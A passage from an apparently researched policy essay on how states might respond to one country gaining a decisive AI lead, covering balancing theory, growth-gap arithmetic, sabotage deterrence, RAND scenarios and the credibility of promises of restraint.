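But the leader might need its partners less. Hendrycks and colleagues expect AI agents to turn capital into labour, so that a country's economic power depends more on its chips than on its population. A country with a vast supply of AI workers would have less use for foreign skills and, eventually, for foreign soldiers. It would still need minerals, energy and land, and until it could make its own advanced chips, it would need Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Allies would therefore get their best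 terms early, while the leader still could not replace what they supplied.

Small states would probably be better off accepting even poor terms from the leading state than having no deal with it, as many countries that aligned with the United States were after 1991. Rivals would gain much less from a deal, because the leader would be unlikely to sell them the AI systems on which its superiority depended.

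### Would governments see it coming?

The United States became the only superpower in 1991 because the Soviet Union collapsed. Few governments expected the collapse, and none could have prevented the American lead by attacking an American project. With AI, companies and officials often announce their plans publicly, so rivals such as China can read them. The American AI company Anthropic, for example, has argued that the United States and its allies could "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading chip controls and copying American models.

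How long they would have to respond depends on how much AI speeds up growth. If two economies start out equal and one grows faster by g a year, compounded continuously, the time until it is twice as large is

t = ln 2 ÷ g

The table also gives the time until the slower economy has 27 per cent of the leader's output, the median for Lind's historical great powers.

| Difference in growth | Time until the ratio is 2 to 1 | Time until the slower economy has 27% |
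|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 14 years | 26 years |
| 35 percentage points | 2 years | 4 years |

A difference of 5 points is ordinary between a fast-growing economy and a mature one. No large economy has sustained an advantage close to 35 points, so the second row shows only what might happen if AI transformed growth in one country first. A ratio of 2 to 1 would not be decisive by itself, since American output in 1999 was about twice Japan's. But two years is very little time to develop new weapons. A government that waited for clear economic evidence of a 35-point difference might not see it until the gap was already large.

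Copying would slow this down. If the slower country adopts the same technology after a delay and then grows just as fast, the ratio between the two economies stops rising. With a 35-point advantage in growth, a delay of eight months would leave the leader's economy about 26 per cent larger, and a delay of two years would leave it about twice as large. Brundage expects that other states will not be far behind by default, and that they will be limited mainly by computing power. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection, also expect leads to be short. They expect governments to hesitate to take dramatic action because the leads will be so uncertain.

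Governments may also be unable to tell how large a lead is, since satellite images can reveal missile silos but not how capable a model is. Sarah Kreps thinks this uncertainty makes the period before AGI dangerous, because states will guess at one another's abilities and intentions. She argues that fast development could be safer than slow if rivals could observe each other's progress. Brundage objects that fast competition already makes companies cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument also depends on openness, and a government that expects a decisive advantage has a strong reason to keep its progress secret.

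*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes how people handled this uncertainty in six runs of a RAND exercise. Participants advised an imaginary American president after reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. They then learned that an American company said it had passed a threshold for AGI and wanted government help. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, and participants wanted a way for the government to find out quickly whether that advantage was real. The exercise suggests that a false belief in decisive superiority could provoke resistance as easily as a true one, though it provides no direct evidence about Chinese leaders.

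### What each explanation predicts

The table applies each explanation to an American lead in AI. Where a cell gives two answers, the first covers the period before superiority is decisive and the second covers the period after.

| Explanation and its condition | Nuclear rivals | Allies | Small states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power gap: resistance looks too costly | Resist, then accept | Accept | Accept |
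| No threat: states do not fear for their sovereignty | Resist | Accept while they trust the leader | Accept, unless the leader is hostile |
| Nuclear deterrence: forces would survive an attack | Accept if the forces look safe and the leader lets the economy grow, otherwise resist | Accept protection or seek a bomb | Accept, or seek a bomb if the leader is hostile |
| Profit: the leader shares the gains | Resist, because it withholds its AI | Accept, on worse terms later | Accept |
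| Misjudgment or weakness: governments fail to respond in time | Resist if they notice early, otherwise accept | Accept | Accept |

The prediction is firmest for small states. Most had little chance of changing the balance of power in the 1990s and would have even less against a leader in AI. A hostile government such as Iran's might try to build a nuclear weapon first, but that would give the leader a reason to attack, as Iran's nuclear program did in 2025 and 2026.

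Allies are harder to predict. They have more to gain from the leader's AI and more to fear from its rivals, but accepting its superiority would also mean giving up their last means of refusing its demands. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, and Germany or Japan might want them if American promises lost more credibility. An ally that disliked its position would probably start by building its own data centres and models, a form of what Layne called leash-slipping, rather than by joining China.

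Most of the explanations predict that nuclear rivals would resist before the AI lead became decisive. After that, the size of the gap alone might make them accept it. They would then be giving in because they had no choice, whereas Germany and Japan accepted American power in the 1990s even though they had the means to do more against it.

### Resistance before the lead is decisive

CNAS divides the competition between the United States and China into four phases: both are pursuing AGI, one is about to reach it, only one has it, and both have it. CNAS warns that these phases may be hard to tell apart if nobody can identify when AGI arrives. If everyone could, the second phase would probably be the most dangerous, because the country behind would have a strong reason to act and still have the means. It might also act in the third phase, since the leader could have AGI without yet having turned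 it into superiority.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect that if one state tried to gain a monopoly on power through AI, its rivals would respond with sabotage. Rivals could secretly disrupt the training of its models, attack its data centres with cyberweapons or, as a last resort, bomb them. They would have reason to act because a superintelligence would endanger them whether the leader controlled it or lost control of it. The threat of sabotage would therefore deter any state from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the situation among the leading AI powers.

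Sabotage serves the same purpose as balancing, which is to prevent another state's dominance, but it falls outside Waltz's definition because it is neither arming nor allying. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean nuclear programmes. But the Allies were already at war with Germany, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. In the early 1960s American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme and decided not to.

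A simple inequality shows when a preventive attack might appeal to a rival. It should attack if

q × d × L > W

where q is the chance that the attack stops the leader, d is the chance that the lead would otherwise become decisive, L is the loss the rival would suffer if it did, and W is the expected cost of the attack, including retaliation. Suppose that L is 100, W is 20 and q is 50 per cent. The attack makes sense only if the rival thinks d is above 40 per cent.

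Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, describes three ways for the leader to discourage such an attack. The leader can protect its data centres and keep spare capacity elsewhere, which lowers q. It can threaten retaliation, which raises W. Or it can reassure its rival that defeat in the race would be tolerable, which lowers L. In this example, halving q or L, or doubling W, would raise the threshold for d from 40 to 80 per cent. Mueller also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI can do. Exaggeration raises the rival's estimate of d.

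Mueller's analysis also exposes a weakness in the sabotage proposal. A small, deniable cyberattack is relatively safe for the attacker but would probably not stop an industry as large and varied as the American one. An attack large enough to do so would be obvious and might start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that better security could gradually rule out covert sabotage and leave only missile strikes, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* concludes that the arrangement would be stable only if each side could see enough of the other's work and could disrupt it.

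Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the AI contest between the United States and China as a game. In the simplest version, the two countries together would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does. With invented numbers, a country might gain 3 if neither sabotages, 4 if only it does, 2 if both do and 1 if only its rival does. Both then choose sabotage and get 2 instead of 3. Root finds that powerful new weapons and the option of striking first make the contest less stable, while cooperation becomes more likely when the model includes dangers to both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

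Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will keep both sides from making a bid for dominance, so that little sabotage is necessary, but in Root's simplest game both sides commit sabotage. The game leaves out another choice, which is to let the leader do the expensive work and then copy it. Mueller thinks China might prefer copying, in the hope of putting AGI to better use than the Americans, and it would then want to spy on American laboratories rather than wreck them. China's record in AI so far fits copying better than preparation for sabotage.

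The leading state might attack as well. CNAS wants American officials to rehearse how they might keep China from reaching AGI, and at what point they would act. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, reports that the recommendations extend to attacks on Chinese data centres. Data centres have already been attacked in wartime, when Iran bombed Amazon's in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026. A peacetime attack on those in China, which has about 600 nuclear warheads, would be far more dangerous.

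Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that belief in an overwhelming first-mover advantage is dangerous in itself. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare defences against an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever reaches AGI first. In the inequality, a more resilient industry would lower q for anyone attacking the United States. Preparing defences would reduce L for the United States if China took the lead, and so weaken the case for attacking China. If both countries did this, whichever was behind would have less reason to panic.

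### What happens after it

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, a RAND report (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025), describes eight possible futures, chosen for their impact rather than their likelihood. In one, "The New '90s", American companies develop AGI in close partnership with the government. Everyone else is more than a year behind in creating it and years behind in using it. The American economy and armed forces pull ahead of everyone else's, and the US government decides who may use the technology and on what terms.

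No counter-coalition forms in the scenario because Pavel and colleagues assume that the United States depends much less on other countries than it does now, that it can keep AGI from hostile states, and that its adversaries are too weak to challenge it. They admit that the historical analogies are weak. The scenario therefore illustrates what acceptance might look like, but it is not evidence that other states would accept American superiority. It also requires a longer lead than the one to eight months that the United States had by most measures in 2026.

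Their alternative scenarios show what happens if those assumptions fail. In "Cold War 2", the United States and China reach roughly equal AGI despite trying to hold each other back, and then compete to make other countries dependent on their systems. In "The Wild Frontier", AGI is cheap enough for many states, companies and criminals to build, and governments everywhere lose power. Neither scenario has a single dominant state for others to balance against.

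Even if other states accepted a state with a decisive AI lead, their acceptance could be unstable. Weisiger notes that the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military strength. He expects that people who suspected foreign AI propaganda behind every friendly message would resist an occupier even more stubbornly. Better surveillance might offset this resistance. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could make a totalitarian government impossible to remove, and a leading state with such tools might control hostile populations much more easily than the Americans could in Iraq. A serious setback for the leading state could also end acceptance, as Napoleon's losses in Russia did, but only if the other states had kept some forces of their own.

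### Could the leader promise restraint?

A believable promise of restraint would lower L, the loss rivals expect, and might make early resistance unnecessary. Ikenberry thought the United States had made such a promise after 1945 by accepting institutions that limited its power. In 2025 and 2026, U.S. allies learned that a new president could strain those commitments within months, but they had ways to respond, such as threatening retaliation over Greenland. A state with decisive AI superiority could break its promise without fear of punishment.

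The promise would be most credible if other states kept some way to enforce it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see into them, so that rivals could still attack them without killing large numbers of people. Mueller agrees that a state can reassure a rival by being vulnerable to punishment, but only if the rival believes the punishment would hurt enough to matter. He adds that leaving American AI exposed would be politically difficult, because private companies own most of it. Leaving it exposed would also remove the protection that discourages attacks.

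Inspections would help only if inspectors could tell peaceful AI from military AI. Vaynman and Volpe think this is very hard, because the same systems serve both purposes and a thorough inspection would reveal commercial and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies agree on standards, such as separate hardware, that make military systems recognisable. Brundage is more hopeful about checking the largest projects. A chip can perform only a limited number of calculations a second, so inspectors who knew where the most advanced chips were could ask a country to account for most of its computing power. That could reveal a hidden project, but a government that had already gained a decisive lead could still expel the inspectors.

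Courts, elections and a free press might restrain a democratic government even if foreign states could not. Fearon doubts that any such mechanism would be secure enough if AI gave a government almost unlimited power. Today a president who wants to misuse the army needs soldiers and officials to obey. If machines took over their work, fewer people would be able to refuse.

A government that wanted other states to trust its promise of restraint would have to give them something it could not easily take back, and do so before its lead became decisive. It could hand over copies of its models, share control of its largest data centres or help other countries build their own chip factories, but each of these would reduce its lead. It therefore could not make its restraint fully credible while keeping the power to impose its will on all other states.
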